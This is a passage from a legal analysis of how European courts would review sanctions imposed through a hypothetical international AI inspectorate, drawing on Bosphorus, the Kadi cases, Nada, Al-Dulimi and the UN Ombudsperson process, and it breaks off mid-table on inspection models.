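The Strasbourg judges first decided that Ireland had had no choice. The regulation applied in Ireland directly, without an Irish statute. The Irish Supreme Court had to refer the question to the European Court of Justice and follow its answer, which settled the case. It could not award the company compensation, because the regulation implicitly ruled that out. The Strasbourg judges treated the regulation, not the Security Council resolution behind it, as the legal basis for the seizure, because the resolution was not part of Irish law. They therefore did not have to rule on the UN, a problem that came up again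 in *Nada* and *Al-Dulimi*, the cases on UN sanctions lists.

The judges then accepted that complying with obligations to an international organisation is a legitimate interest of considerable weight. They held that a state's actions to meet such obligations are justified "as long as" the organisation protects fundamental rights in a manner at least equivalent to the Convention. The Solange rulings take their name from the German for this phrase. By "equivalent" the judges meant comparable, because requiring identical protection could obstruct international cooperation. If protection is comparable, the court presumes that a state respected the Convention when it did no more than its obligations required. The complainant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection was manifestly deficient in the particular case.

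The European Court of Human Rights found that the Community's protection met that standard. The Luxembourg court had treated fundamental rights as a condition of lawful Community action for decades, and it regularly cited the Convention. Enforcement was the harder question, because private parties had only limited access to the Luxembourg court. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged this but was satisfied, essentially because private parties could rely on Community law in national courts. An Irish or German judge hearing a company's case, for example, could refer a question to the Luxembourg court and had to apply the answer. Private parties could also sue the Community's institutions for damages, and they benefited indirectly from cases that the member states and institutions could bring.

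An inspectorate that had immunity and worked outside national legal systems could not rely on national courts in this way. Its own tribunal would have to provide most of the protection that the judges had credited to the member states' courts.

After examining the Community at length, the judges decided the company's own case in two short paragraphs. They noted the nature of the seizure, the purpose of the sanctions and the Luxembourg ruling, and concluded that the machinery for enforcing rights had not malfunctioned.

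Seven of the seventeen judges agreed with the result but wrote separately about the reasoning. Six of them, led by Christos Rozakis, objected that the majority had assessed the Community system in the abstract, when a judge can weigh a burden against its purpose only in a concrete case. They thought the majority had given too little weight to the company's weak position before the Luxembourg court. The Irish Supreme Court, not the company, decided to refer the question there, and such a reference is not an appeal. The six also worried that the "manifestly deficient" test would let states acting under Community law fall below the minimum that applied to everyone else, because the Convention is itself a minimum standard and the test catches only manifest failures.

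The seventh, Georg Ress, thought the airline's loss was no more than a trading company must accept when the public interest is so strong. In his view, the court could have said only that, and the presumption was "unnecessary and even dangerous". Ress also noted that the majority had examined procedures but had hardly considered how well the European Court of Justice protected property. He expected later cases to examine the level of protection for each right separately, much as the German Constitutional Court has done since 2019.

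### The test as a decision procedure

The legal scholar Tobias Lock described the 2005 judgment as a two-stage test, which asks whether the organisation's protection is equivalent and then whether the complainant has rebutted the presumption. Later judgments made the conditions more explicit. Someone defending a state in Strasbourg today would have to get past four questions:

1. Did the state only carry out a strict duty? If it had discretion, the court reviews its conduct in the ordinary way.
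2. Does the organisation offer comparable protection, both in the rights it recognises and in the machinery that enforces them? If not, ordinary review follows.
3. Was that machinery fully used? If not, the result is again ordinary review.
4. Was protection manifestly deficient in this case? If not, the court finds no violation and stops there. If it was, the presumption falls away.

A state that loses the presumption can still win the case, but it has to justify what it did as it would justify a decision of its own.

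The presumption often does not apply because the state had discretion. *European Union law in the Court's case-law* (2025), a guide by the European Court of Human Rights' registry, gives the example of *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011). Belgium had sent an asylum seeker back to Greece under an EU regulation that assigned his case to the Greek authorities. The presumption did not apply because the same regulation allowed Belgium to keep the case. In another case, an Irish mussel company complained of restrictions that Ireland had imposed after losing a case at the EU's Court of Justice. Ireland had to obey that judgment, but it had been free to negotiate with the European Commission about how, and that was enough discretion to exclude the presumption. By contrast, a judge who has to assess facts before executing a European arrest warrant does not have discretion in this sense, because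 the Court of Justice's case law closely defines what the judge may consider.

Under an AI treaty, a state's discretion would depend on whether the text said "shall" or "may". If member states "shall" stop chip deliveries to an operator once the Inspectorate reports a breach, Germany could argue in Strasbourg that it had no choice about the data centre near Frankfurt. If they "may" take appropriate measures, Germany would answer for stopping the deliveries as its own decision. The stricter wording helps a state only if the Inspectorate also offers comparable protection of fundamental rights. Without that protection, the state cannot rely on the presumption and may be unable to reconcile its obligations under the treaty and the Convention.

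The European Court of Human Rights has answered the second question in the EU's favour since 2005. It says one important reason is now Article 52(3) of the EU Charter, which gives Charter rights the same meaning and scope as the Convention rights they correspond to. The Court has added that it will watch whether EU law follows this rule.

In *Michaud v. France* (2012), the organisation passed the second question but the state failed the third. EU directives on money laundering required lawyers to report suspicions about their clients, and a Paris lawyer argued that the French rules implementing them violated professional confidentiality. France's highest administrative court rejected his challenge and declined to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, which had never examined the point. The presumption therefore did not apply. The Strasbourg court reviewed the French rules in full and found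 that they did not violate the Convention.

In *Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016), the Strasbourg court said that national judges need not refer a question to the EU Court of Justice if no serious question about fundamental rights arises, or if the EU court has already answered it. The applicant was a Latvian who had signed for a debt to a Cypriot company. A court in Cyprus ordered him to pay, in proceedings he said he had known nothing about, and the Latvian courts enforced the judgment under an EU regulation that makes such enforcement almost automatic. He had not asked for a reference or explained how the regulation might conflict with fundamental rights. The Strasbourg court held that the EU's mechanism for protecting those rights had been used as fully as the case required.

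He came closer to succeeding on the fourth question. The Latvian Supreme Court had not checked whether he could still challenge the judgment in Cyprus. The European Court of Human Rights said that applying a rule so literally and automatically could in theory amount to a manifest deficiency. The Court found no such deficiency here because Cypriot law offered him a remedy that he had not used.

In *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), Moldovan became the first complainant to rebut the presumption. France had surrendered both men to Romania on arrest warrants. The French judges had solid evidence that Moldovan would face inhuman conditions in a Romanian prison, but they sent him anyway. The Court found the protection of his rights manifestly deficient and held that France had violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment.

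Bivolaru's case differed because Sweden had recognised him as a refugee before Romania joined the EU. Whether that status should have stopped the surrender was a serious question that the EU's Court of Justice had never answered, and the French courts had not referred it there. The presumption therefore did not apply. The Strasbourg court carried out an ordinary review and found no violation, although it had found one in the other man's case, where the presumption did apply.

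Moldovan was the first to rebut the presumption, after sixteen years, and relied on a right that allows no exceptions. A company complaining about lost chips would rely on the right to property, which allows many. The operator near Frankfurt would still have a chance in Strasbourg that it does not have in Karlsruhe. A tribunal would probably not be manifestly deficient for misreading the shipping records, but it might be for refusing to look at them. Ress would have found a manifest deficiency where a tribunal lacked jurisdiction, interpreted access to itself too narrowly, or departed from settled Strasbourg case law on the main point in dispute.

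### Organisations outside the EU

In each case so far, a state took part in the disputed action. Ireland held the plane, and France surrendered the prisoner. An inspectorate with its own staff might act without any state taking part, and the court has repeatedly dismissed complaints against states in such cases. When an official dismissed by the European Commission brought a case against fifteen member states, the court found that none of them had taken part in the dispute, so he had not been within their jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights' *ECHR Leading judgments on EU Law* (2024) lists *Boivin* (2008) for the same point outside the EU. That case concerned a staff dispute decided by the International Labour Organization's tribunal, in which the 34 states named by the applicant had not intervened.

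*Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009) suggests that, despite these decisions, a government could not protect itself by leaving everything to the Inspectorate. A NATO employee in Brussels had challenged an increase in his pension contributions before NATO's appeals board, which sat in private. No Italian or Belgian official had handled his case, but he attacked the appeals procedure itself as well as the decision in his case, and the two states had helped to set that procedure up. The court therefore asked whether Italy and Belgium, when they transferred powers to NATO, could have believed in good faith that its way of settling disputes did not flagrantly breach the Convention. It decided that they could, and that private hearings were not a manifest deficiency in an organisation like NATO.

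*Gasparini* helps an inspectorate in one respect, because its tribunal would also need closed sessions when it handled military or commercial secrets. But the case concerned an employee's pension contributions. A company that had never agreed to work for the inspectorate, and that lost its chip supply because of a report, would have a stronger claim to an open hearing. The case also moves the test back to the signing of the treaty, so states would have to show that the procedure looked fair when they agreed to it. This is easier if the negotiators recorded why they thought so. The Strasbourg court had already looked for an alternative remedy in *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), when it accepted an organisation's immunity from suit.

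The other warning comes from Norway, which is not in the EU but applies much of EU law through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA). In *Konkurrenten.no v. Norway* (2019), a bus company complained about proceedings before the court of the European Free Trade Association, which hears disputes about EEA law. The European Court of Human Rights held that in principle the presumption does not cover EEA law, even though much of its content is EU law, and repeated this in a Norwegian trade union case in 2021.

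In *Konkurrenten.no*, the European Court of Human Rights gave two reasons why the Bosphorus presumption does not in principle apply to EEA law. First, the EEA Agreement does not itself give its rules direct effect in national law or precedence over it. Second, the agreement neither includes the EU Charter nor refers to the Convention or any similar text. The EFTA Court had said that it interprets the agreement in the light of fundamental rights, but this did not make up for the lack of any such text in the agreement itself.

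A clause binding the Inspectorate to the Convention rights would deal with the second reason. The first is harder to deal with, because few treaties have direct effect and precedence of the EU kind, and many states would refuse to sign an AI treaty that did. A strict reading of *Konkurrenten.no* might confine the presumption to organisations that resemble the EU. That reading has some logic, because a state whose courts can still refuse to apply an organisation's rule does not face the conflict of duties that Ireland faced. *Gasparini* suggests a broader reading, since the court used the language of the Bosphorus test for NATO, which has nothing like direct effect.

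The design that raises the fewest problems at Germany's Constitutional Court may therefore be the least likely to earn the presumption from the European Court of Human Rights. If national officials carry out the inspections and national courts review them, Germany transfers few sovereign powers, but it also keeps more discretion and remains fully responsible under the Convention. That is probably a good trade-off, because Germany's own courts would correct most mistakes before anyone reached the European Court.

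If the drafters wanted the presumption anyway, the defendant state would have to make the case for it. The Inspectorate could at most ask to intervene, as the European Commission did in *Bosphorus*. The state would need to show which rights bind the Inspectorate, who enforces them, how a company reaches the tribunal, directly or through a national court, and what remedies the tribunal can grant a company that wins. It would also need evidence of how the system works in practice, which a new tribunal could not supply at first. The Inspectorate might win the presumption only after the European Court of Human Rights had spent several years reviewing its members' conduct in full and found little wrong. Even then the finding would be provisional, because the court reserved the right to reconsider equivalence whenever an organisation's protection of rights changes.

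Until then, the member states could still defend themselves under ordinary review, in which the judges weigh the burden on the company against the reasons for it. The judges have long recognised the value of international cooperation, and a fair procedure would count heavily in a state's favour even without the presumption.

### Does the EU enjoy a privilege?

Critics have called the presumption a double standard since the judgment was issued. Switzerland and Norway belong to the Convention but have never joined the EU. If Switzerland impounds a plane under its own law, the Court asks whether the seizure was proportionate, but if Ireland impounds one under an EU regulation, the Court asks only whether the protection of rights was manifestly deficient. The owner has lost the same thing in both cases. Judge Ress could have accepted some priority for international cooperation if all the Convention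 states had also been members of the organisation, but they were not. A country like Norway that ratified the Convention on the understanding that every state had the same obligations might reasonably consider this unfair.

Defenders of the presumption point out that Ireland could not have released the plane without breaking Community law, and that a finding against it would have punished it for honouring its commitments. The European Court of Human Rights gives this dilemma as a main reason for the presumption, together with the interests of international cooperation. If the court re-examined each decision from the beginning, members would have an excuse to delay complying until it ruled, and some would do so. The court exercises this restraint only if the organisation itself provides comparable protection.

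This defence is strong on the general rule but weaker on how the court applied it in 2005. The Strasbourg court dealt with the airline's own losses in two paragraphs, which respect for the Luxembourg judges did not require. It could have examined whether anyone had weighed the continued seizure after October 1994, when Yugoslav Airlines' other planes were flying again, and still have found for Ireland. The later conditions answer part of the criticism. Under *Michaud*, the presumption does not apply when nobody in Luxembourg has looked at the right in question, and in *Avotiņš* the court warned national judges against applying EU rules mechanically.

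The practical advantage also looks smaller than the principle suggests. The French lawyer and Bivolaru both received full review and lost, and Ress believed the airline would have lost with full review too. The presumption probably changes few results, but it determines how much of an explanation the losing party gets, which matters to people who have lost a business.

### Accession and the state of the law in December 2026

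*The Court's case-law on immigration matters*, a paper the European Court of Human Rights wrote for the governments of the Council of Europe in February 2026, confirms that the court still presumes equivalent protection by the EU. Recent cases have added little to the test. The court's *ECHR / EU* selects three judgments from the first three months of 2026: a deportation from Sweden, the transfer of a Polish judge, and Italian tax officials' access to bank records. Its summaries do not mention the presumption.

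A Ukrainian case from October 2025 is closer to what a sanctioned chip operator might face, though it does not involve the presumption. Ukraine had frozen the assets of a lottery company over alleged money laundering and links with Russia. The company objected that the allegations were speculative and that no court had established them. According to the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026), the court found that the sanctions did not violate the right to property, but that the lack of a proper way to contest them violated the right to an effective remedy, even though Ukraine was at war.

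A larger change would come if the EU joined the Convention. Its treaty has required it to do so since 2009, but the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg has been the main obstacle. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) recounts that the court ruled in 1996 that the Community had no power to join, and in December 2014 that the first draft agreement was incompatible with the EU treaties. Negotiators provisionally agreed a revised text in March 2023. In 2025 the European Commission asked the court whether the revised text is acceptable, and the judges will hear arguments on 7 and 8 December 2026.

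The difficult subject is foreign policy, where the Luxembourg court has limited jurisdiction. In 2014 it refused to let Strasbourg review foreign policy acts that it could not review itself. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that it should refuse again because the treaties have not changed since. But the case law changed in September 2024, when Luxembourg held in *KS and KD* that EU courts can hear claims about foreign policy measures that are not directly related to political or strategic choices. Some foreign policy acts remain outside their jurisdiction, and the outcome is hard to predict.

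Even after a favourable opinion, accession would need a unanimous vote in the Council, the European Parliament's consent and the approval of every member state under its own constitution (Council of the EU, 2025). The agreement also relies on internal EU rules whose content is still unknown, a difficulty that *EU Accession to the ECHR* discusses. Drafters of an AI treaty in 2027 should not count on the EU acceding before the treaty is complete.

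If the EU joins the Convention, a company will be able to bring a case against it in the Strasbourg court after trying the EU's own courts. Where a member state could have avoided a violation only by disregarding EU law, the EU could become a co-respondent, a second defendant bound by the judgment. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency describes a procedure for cases like *Michaud*, under which the Strasbourg court would pause the case so that the EU's court in Luxembourg could examine the EU rule first.

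These arrangements would remove much of the reason for the presumption. In a case like Bosphorus, Ireland would no longer be the only defendant over a rule it could not change, because the EU would be in court to defend its regulation. The negotiators also wanted the Convention's controls to apply to the EU, as far as possible, in the same way as to other parties, which is hard to reconcile with a lighter standard for EU law. The Strasbourg court created the presumption and no state can make it stop using it, so it could still keep it, and might well do so for a time out of respect for the EU's own court in Luxembourg. But the six judges who criticised the presumption in 2005 pointed out that the EU had not yet joined the Convention, and their objection to a double standard would be harder to answer once it had.

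Under Article 59(2) of the Convention, the European Union is the only organisation that can join, so the Inspectorate could do so only if all 46 states agreed to an amendment. Its European member states would remain the defendants in Strasbourg, along with the EU if it had acceded to the Convention and signed the AI treaty.

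## UN sanctions lists: what courts did when a security body offered no remedy

The European Court of Human Rights did not have to rule on the United Nations in *Bosphorus*. But the question arose again because the UN Security Council had meanwhile begun naming private people and firms as supporters of terrorism and requiring every state to freeze their money.

The UN sanctions lists are the closest precedent for an AI inspectorate. In both cases, an international security body that cannot be sued makes a finding against a named person or company, using evidence that governments keep secret, and member states then impose the consequences. The main difference is that sanctions are more severe, because a listed company loses the use of everything it owns, while the data centre operator near Frankfurt would lose its chip supply.

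### How listing worked

Resolution 1267 of October 1999 required states to freeze the Taliban's funds to pressure the Taliban into handing over Osama bin Laden. It also created a Sanctions Committee of all fifteen Security Council members. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden's associates and told the committee to keep a list of them, based on information from states and regional organisations. When a government proposed a name, the committee added it unless another member objected. The committee did not hear the person concerned, and in the early years it did not give its reasons.

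The European Court of Justice's *Kadi v Council & Commission* (2008) shows how quickly a listing took effect. The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a businessman from Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 17 October 2001, and the Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in Stockholm, on 9 November. The European Commission copied Kadi's name into a Community regulation two days after his listing, and Al Barakaat's three days after its own. Anyone in the Community who held their money then had to freeze it. The ban was so broad that a land registry could not record a sale of property to a listed buyer. The Security Council did not allow exceptions for food, rent and medical treatment until December 2002, and even then the committee could block them.

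Kadi and Al Barakaat could not go to a UN court, because none hears complaints from individuals, and immunity protects the committee from national courts. Kadi could ask a government to take up his case with the committee, but governments have no general duty to do so. Suing a state or the Community looked equally unpromising, since either would answer that the Security Council had left it no choice.

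That answer rests on Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which a member's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Together, the two articles seem to place a Council resolution above the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU treaties. The rule makes sense because money can get around sanctions if even a few countries opt out, and the Council could hardly cut off al-Qaeda's funds if it first had to satisfy the courts of every member state.

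The Community's Court of First Instance accepted most of this argument in 2005. It held that it could not review the regulation, because the Community had only done what the Council required. It made one exception, for *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law from which no state may depart. It found no breach of those rules. France, the Netherlands and Britain thought even this exception went too far. They added that the rights to property and a fair hearing allow limitations, and so could not be *jus cogens*.

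### Kadi I: the court reviews the regulation

Kadi and Al Barakaat appealed. Britain argued that duties under the UN Charter took priority even over the Community's constitutional principles. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice rejected that argument and set aside the 2005 rulings. It held that an international agreement cannot override the constitutional principles of the Community's founding treaty, including the principle that the court reviews every Community act for compliance with fundamental rights. The court said it would review only the regulation, not the resolution behind it, so a ruling against the regulation would not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. It added that the Charter lets each UN member choose how to carry out resolutions under its own law. Even if the Charter ranked within Community law, it would be above ordinary regulations but below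 the treaty and fundamental rights.

The distinction between regulation and resolution does little to help a government that has to obey both. If a court permanently annuls the freeze and the state releases the money, the state breaches the UN Charter. The judges left that conflict unresolved and decided only that Article 103 does not settle it inside the Community's own legal order.

The Commission had a fallback argument, closely resembling Solange II, that the court should not intervene so long as the UN's own administrative review gave listed people an acceptable chance to be heard. The court found that review clearly inadequate. Since 2006 listed people had been able to send delisting requests directly to a "focal point", an office in the UN Secretariat. But the committee still decided by consensus, so any member could keep a name on the list. Petitioners could not argue their own case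 or send a lawyer, because only the government of their country of residence or citizenship could submit observations. The committee did not have to disclose its evidence or explain a refusal.

It is unclear whether a better UN procedure would have changed the result. The judges said that the existence of the procedure could not give the regulation general immunity from review, which suggests that they would have reviewed it anyway. But they then relied on the procedure's defects, which would have been unnecessary if no procedure could suffice. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, had thought that effective review by an independent UN tribunal might have released the Community from its duty to provide its own review.

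The case was easy on the facts because the Council of the EU had never told Kadi or Al Barakaat what the evidence against them was. The judges accepted that the authorities did not have to give notice or hold a hearing beforehand, since a freeze works only if the target has no time to move the money. But the authorities did have to give reasons, so far as possible, when they listed someone or as soon as they could afterwards. Without reasons, a person cannot tell whether it is worth suing, and a court has nothing to review.

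The Council of the EU maintained that no Community court could examine evidence of this kind, and it produced none. The judges found that the Community had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to an effective remedy and to property. They said the importance of fighting terrorism could in principle justify a freeze, but this one covered all his assets and had lasted since 2001, and he had never had an opportunity to put his case.

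The court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned the two applicants, but kept it in force for up to three months because they could otherwise have moved their money before a new freeze, and because the listings might still prove justified after a proper procedure.

### Kadi II: what secret evidence requires

The Commission used the three months to obtain a summary of reasons from the Sanctions Committee, send it to Kadi and read his comments. It then kept him on the list. According to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*, the main allegation was that he had founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity the committee connected with bin Laden's network. Kadi sued again and won in 2010 before the General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance. The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed.

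The European Court of Justice (2013) dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013. It also explained, in far more detail than in 2008, what has to happen when part of the evidence is secret:

1. The authority gives the person its reasons, at least in the form of the UN's summary. They must be specific enough to answer.
2. The authority considers the reply carefully and impartially. If necessary, it asks the Sanctions Committee for more information.
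3. If the person goes to court, the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded. The person does not have to prove a negative.
4. The judges may ask for the underlying material, confidential or not. If the authority says that the person may not see it, the judges look at it themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified.
5. If the secrecy is not justified and the authority still refuses disclosure, the judges leave that material out of account. If it is justified, they look for a compromise, such as a summary of the contents, and consider how far they can rely on evidence that the person could not answer.
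6. One reason that is detailed, supported by evidence and serious enough is sufficient to uphold the listing.

Kadi's listing failed at the third step. According to *Commission v. Kadi*, most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but the authorities produced no evidence for them once he denied them. Courthouse News attributed this to a refusal to present evidence on grounds of national security. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) gives a simpler and, I think, better explanation, which is that the Commission had no evidence to present because the UN had given it only the summary. A European authority that stopped chip deliveries based on an inspectorate's two-page breach report would be in the same position.

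In the second case, Advocate General Yves Bot had recommended much lighter review, but the judges did not follow him. By then the judgment made little practical difference to Kadi. FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) reported that the UN had lifted its own measures in 2012, nearly eleven years after the first freeze.

The Luxembourg judges left open which technique courts should use to handle secret evidence. In 2008 they cited *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), in which the Strasbourg court described a Canadian method where a security-cleared lawyer questions the state's witnesses without the person concerned or their own lawyer present. After *Chahal*, Britain introduced "special advocates", who see the secret file but generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), about detained foreign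 terrorism suspects, the Strasbourg court accepted special advocates only where the suspect knew enough about the allegations to give them useful instructions. The EU's General Court had no procedure for relying on evidence withheld from one side until it adopted new rules in 2015.

### Nada and Al-Dulimi: Strasbourg looks for a way round the conflict

Switzerland is outside the EU, so people challenging its sanctions had to go to the European Court of Human Rights. Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman in his seventies, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. The Sanctions Committee listed him in November 2001. Two months later the Security Council added a travel ban, which required states to stop listed people from entering or crossing their territory. Nada could not leave Campione without crossing Switzerland, so the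 Swiss ban confined him there for at least six years.

Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 because they found nothing to support the accusations. Switzerland did not tell the Sanctions Committee this until September 2009, the same month the committee delisted him.

In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, found unanimously that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy. It accepted that the travel ban was clearly worded, but found that Switzerland had some latitude in applying it and could have done more to take account of his age, his health and the unusual location of his home. The judges said that, because of this latitude, they did not have to decide whether the UN Charter ranked above the Convention.

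In the next case, the Security Council's resolution seemed to leave states no latitude. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Resolution 1483 required states to "freeze without delay" the assets of people connected with the former government and transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. JusticeInfo's *Iraqi Wins UN Sanctions Case Against Switzerland* describes Khalaf Al-Dulimi as the suspected finance chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services. Switzerland froze his assets and those of his Panamanian company, Montana Management, in 2004 and ordered their confiscation in 2006, according to Mondaq (2016). The Swiss courts dismissed his challenge because Article 25 of the UN Charter bound Switzerland to obey, according to the American Society of International Law. The Swiss Federal Court checked only that the names were on the UN list.

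In November 2013 a Chamber found, by four votes to three, that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing. The Chamber applied the equivalent protection test from *Bosphorus* to the UN. Switzerland had no discretion, but petitioners on the Iraq list could turn only to the focal point, which the Chamber held was not comparable protection. It therefore reviewed the Swiss decisions in the ordinary way. The Chamber reasoned that national courts had to provide some judicial review of UN listings as long as the UN had no effective and independent judicial review of its own.

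The case then went to the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which reached the same result by 15 votes to 2 in *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), but avoided the equivalent protection test. It presumed, as it had in *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), a case about British internment in Iraq, that the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so in clear and explicit language. Resolution 1483 did not expressly stop national courts from checking whether a listing was arbitrary, so Switzerland could have obeyed both the Council and the Convention. On this reading, there was no conflict for Article 103 to resolve, and the judges did not need to decide whether the UN's protection was equivalent.

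European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016) reports that the Swiss authorities had a duty to make sure the listings were not arbitrary before imposing the sanctions. The Grand Chamber wanted the applicants to have a genuine chance to show a court that the listings were arbitrary, but it did not award them damages.

The Chamber's approach gives an international body a reason to set up a good tribunal, because a state could then rely on the presumption. Under the Grand Chamber's approach, the tribunal's quality matters only if the Security Council expressly excludes national courts. The Grand Chamber also requires national courts only to check for arbitrariness, which is a lighter review than the examination in *Kadi II* of whether each reason has evidence behind it.

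Several Strasbourg judges wrote separately that the resolution could not be read the way the majority read it. They had a point, because a state that waits for its courts to hear evidence, perhaps for years, is not transferring assets at once. But the majority's reading allowed the court to protect Al-Dulimi without announcing that it would disregard the Security Council, which the Luxembourg court had come close to doing in 2008.

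### The UN's repairs

The focal point was the first reform. The Security Council made a more important one in December 2009, fifteen months after *Kadi I*, when it created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers ISIL. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) describe both reforms as part of a longer campaign for fair procedures, led since 2005 by a group of states that today includes Germany and Switzerland.

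A listed person or company petitions the Ombudsperson directly. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments, then begins a dialogue with the petitioner, putting the allegations to them and usually interviewing them in person. The Ombudsperson then reports to the Sanctions Committee and recommends keeping or removing the name. The recommendation depends on whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, regardless of what information the committee had when it first added the name.

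At first the committee could ignore a recommendation. The Security Council reversed the default in 2011, according to a notice republished by the Insurance Commission of The Bahamas. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after a fixed period unless all fifteen members want to keep it or the matter goes to the Council. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays.

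The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur soumis en application de la résolution 2734* (2025) gives the most recent figures available. By 28 March 2025 the Office had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 cases had completed the process. Petitioners succeeded in 72 of those cases and failed in 33. The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 companies or other entities off the list. Lawyers had helped in 64 of the 112 cases.

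The Ombudsperson's access to secret evidence depends on what governments agree to share. The office had 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified material, and one other state decided case by case whether to share it. The office's full reports are not public. In September 2024 one state proposed publishing them in cases where the petitioner had succeeded. The Ombudsperson replied that publication must not make governments less willing to provide information.

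The office also depends heavily on one person. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) reported that the post was vacant from August 2017 until May 2018. Richard Malanjum of Malaysia, whose term was due to run until February 2027, resigned effective 1 October 2025. During his last year in office, a UN cash shortage left no money for travel, and the committee had to extend one case by two months so that he could later interview the petitioner in person. The Security Council has extended the office's mandate to June 2027, but the office is not a permanent institution, as a court would be.

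People on the UN's other sanctions lists still have to use the focal point. The Council agreed in 2024 to improve the focal point's procedures, but the UN said the new rules would apply only once the Secretary-General had appointed someone to run it.

Names can also stay on a list long after they serve any purpose. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) includes a man whose own entry said he was reportedly killed by a drone in October 2012. The committee removed him in May 2026. A register of breaches at AI companies would need expiry dates, or a duty to review each entry that is more effective than the committee's was in this case.

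### Whether an Ombudsperson is enough

Supporters of the Ombudsperson's office can point out that more than two thirds of completed petitions have succeeded, while Kadi's two lawsuits took over a decade. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, was told early on that European courts were unlikely to accept her office. According to a United Nations press release, she answered that many of the criticisms had not applied in practice and that she meant to use her powers as aggressively as she could. Lang (2021), in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law*, treats her office as a way of adjudicating without a court, and concludes from the negotiations that a court was never a realistic option.

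Ben Emmerson, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objected in 2012 that the Ombudsperson could neither decide a delisting nor compel states to hand over information, the Charity & Security Network reports. In 2013, the EU Court of Justice acknowledged the improvements at the UN but held in *Kadi II* that listed people still had no guarantee of effective judicial protection, citing *Nada* in support.

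The two sides are partly answering different questions. The success rate is good evidence that petitioners should use the office. But a court deciding whether to give up its own review has to consider what happens when the committee disagrees with the Ombudsperson or a government will not share its file. In either case, the petitioner has no enforceable right. An ombudsperson alone would not satisfy Solange II either, but one might still help an AI inspectorate make quick corrections, provided that a tribunal backed it.

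### An inspectorate founded on a Security Council resolution

One advantage of founding an AI inspectorate by a binding Security Council resolution is that it would apply to every UN member at once, without ratification. Germany would also have no new treaty to approve, so opponents could not challenge an act of approval before the Federal Constitutional Court. All five permanent members of the Council would have to vote for the resolution or abstain. That looks unlikely at present, but a serious accident could change that quickly, as the attacks of September 2001 did for sanctions.

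Article 103 would protect such a body from European courts much less than its drafters might hope. If the EU stopped chip deliveries to the operator near Frankfurt after a breach report, the European Court of Justice would review the EU's measure in full. If the operator denied the breach, the EU would need evidence, which it would have only if the Inspectorate had shared its chip counts and photographs as well as its conclusion. The resolution should therefore require the Inspectorate to share its file with the authorities that act on its reports, and let judges see the confidential parts.

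Evidence should often be easier to share than it was in the terrorism cases, because a count of chips does not expose an informant. Sharing would be difficult when an inspection began with one state's intelligence about a hidden site, or when readers would learn from safety test results how to misuse a model.

If Germany stopped the deliveries under its own law, the European Court of Human Rights would probably follow the Grand Chamber in *Al-Dulimi* and read the resolution as allowing review by German judges. Drafters could prevent that by expressly banning national review, but that would be risky because the court would then have to answer the question it has avoided since *Nada*. If it answered as the Chamber did in 2013, a body without a tribunal would lose. Expressly permitting national courts to check for arbitrariness would be safer in Europe, but it would worry governments that distrust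 their rivals' courts, and they would be right to ask for an international tribunal instead.

The operator would have its weakest case in Strasbourg if the Inspectorate were an organ of the Security Council and its own staff carried out the search. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the Strasbourg court declined to hear complaints about the international presence in Kosovo because it attributed the disputed conduct to the UN rather than to the states that had sent troops. Germany could rely on that decision, but the operator could reply with a distinction that the European Court of Justice drew in *Kadi I*: the events in Kosovo had happened outside the defendant states' territory and without a decision by their authorities. An inspection near Frankfurt would happen on German soil, and if the operator refused entry, German officials would almost certainly have to order it to open the building.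 The operator could challenge that order in a German court because it would be a German act.

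## First choice: who carries out the inspection

The operator near Frankfurt can go to a German court to challenge an order to open its data centre only if a German official gave the order. Much therefore depends on the article of the charter that specifies who may enter a building and who may order it opened.

There are three main ways to write that article. Under direct inspection, the Inspectorate's staff may order a company to admit them. Under escorted inspection, the same staff inspect the site, but national officials go with them and only those officials may compel anyone to cooperate. Under national inspection, each state's own officials inspect companies under common rules, and the Inspectorate checks the officials' work. In civil aviation, similarly, national authorities inspect airlines and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits the authorities.

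For a site in Germany, the legal effects would be roughly these:

| | Direct inspection | Escorted inspection | National inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in the Basic Law | Transfer of sovereign powers, Article 24(1) | Ordinary treaty, Article 59(2) | Ordinary treaty, Article 59(2) |
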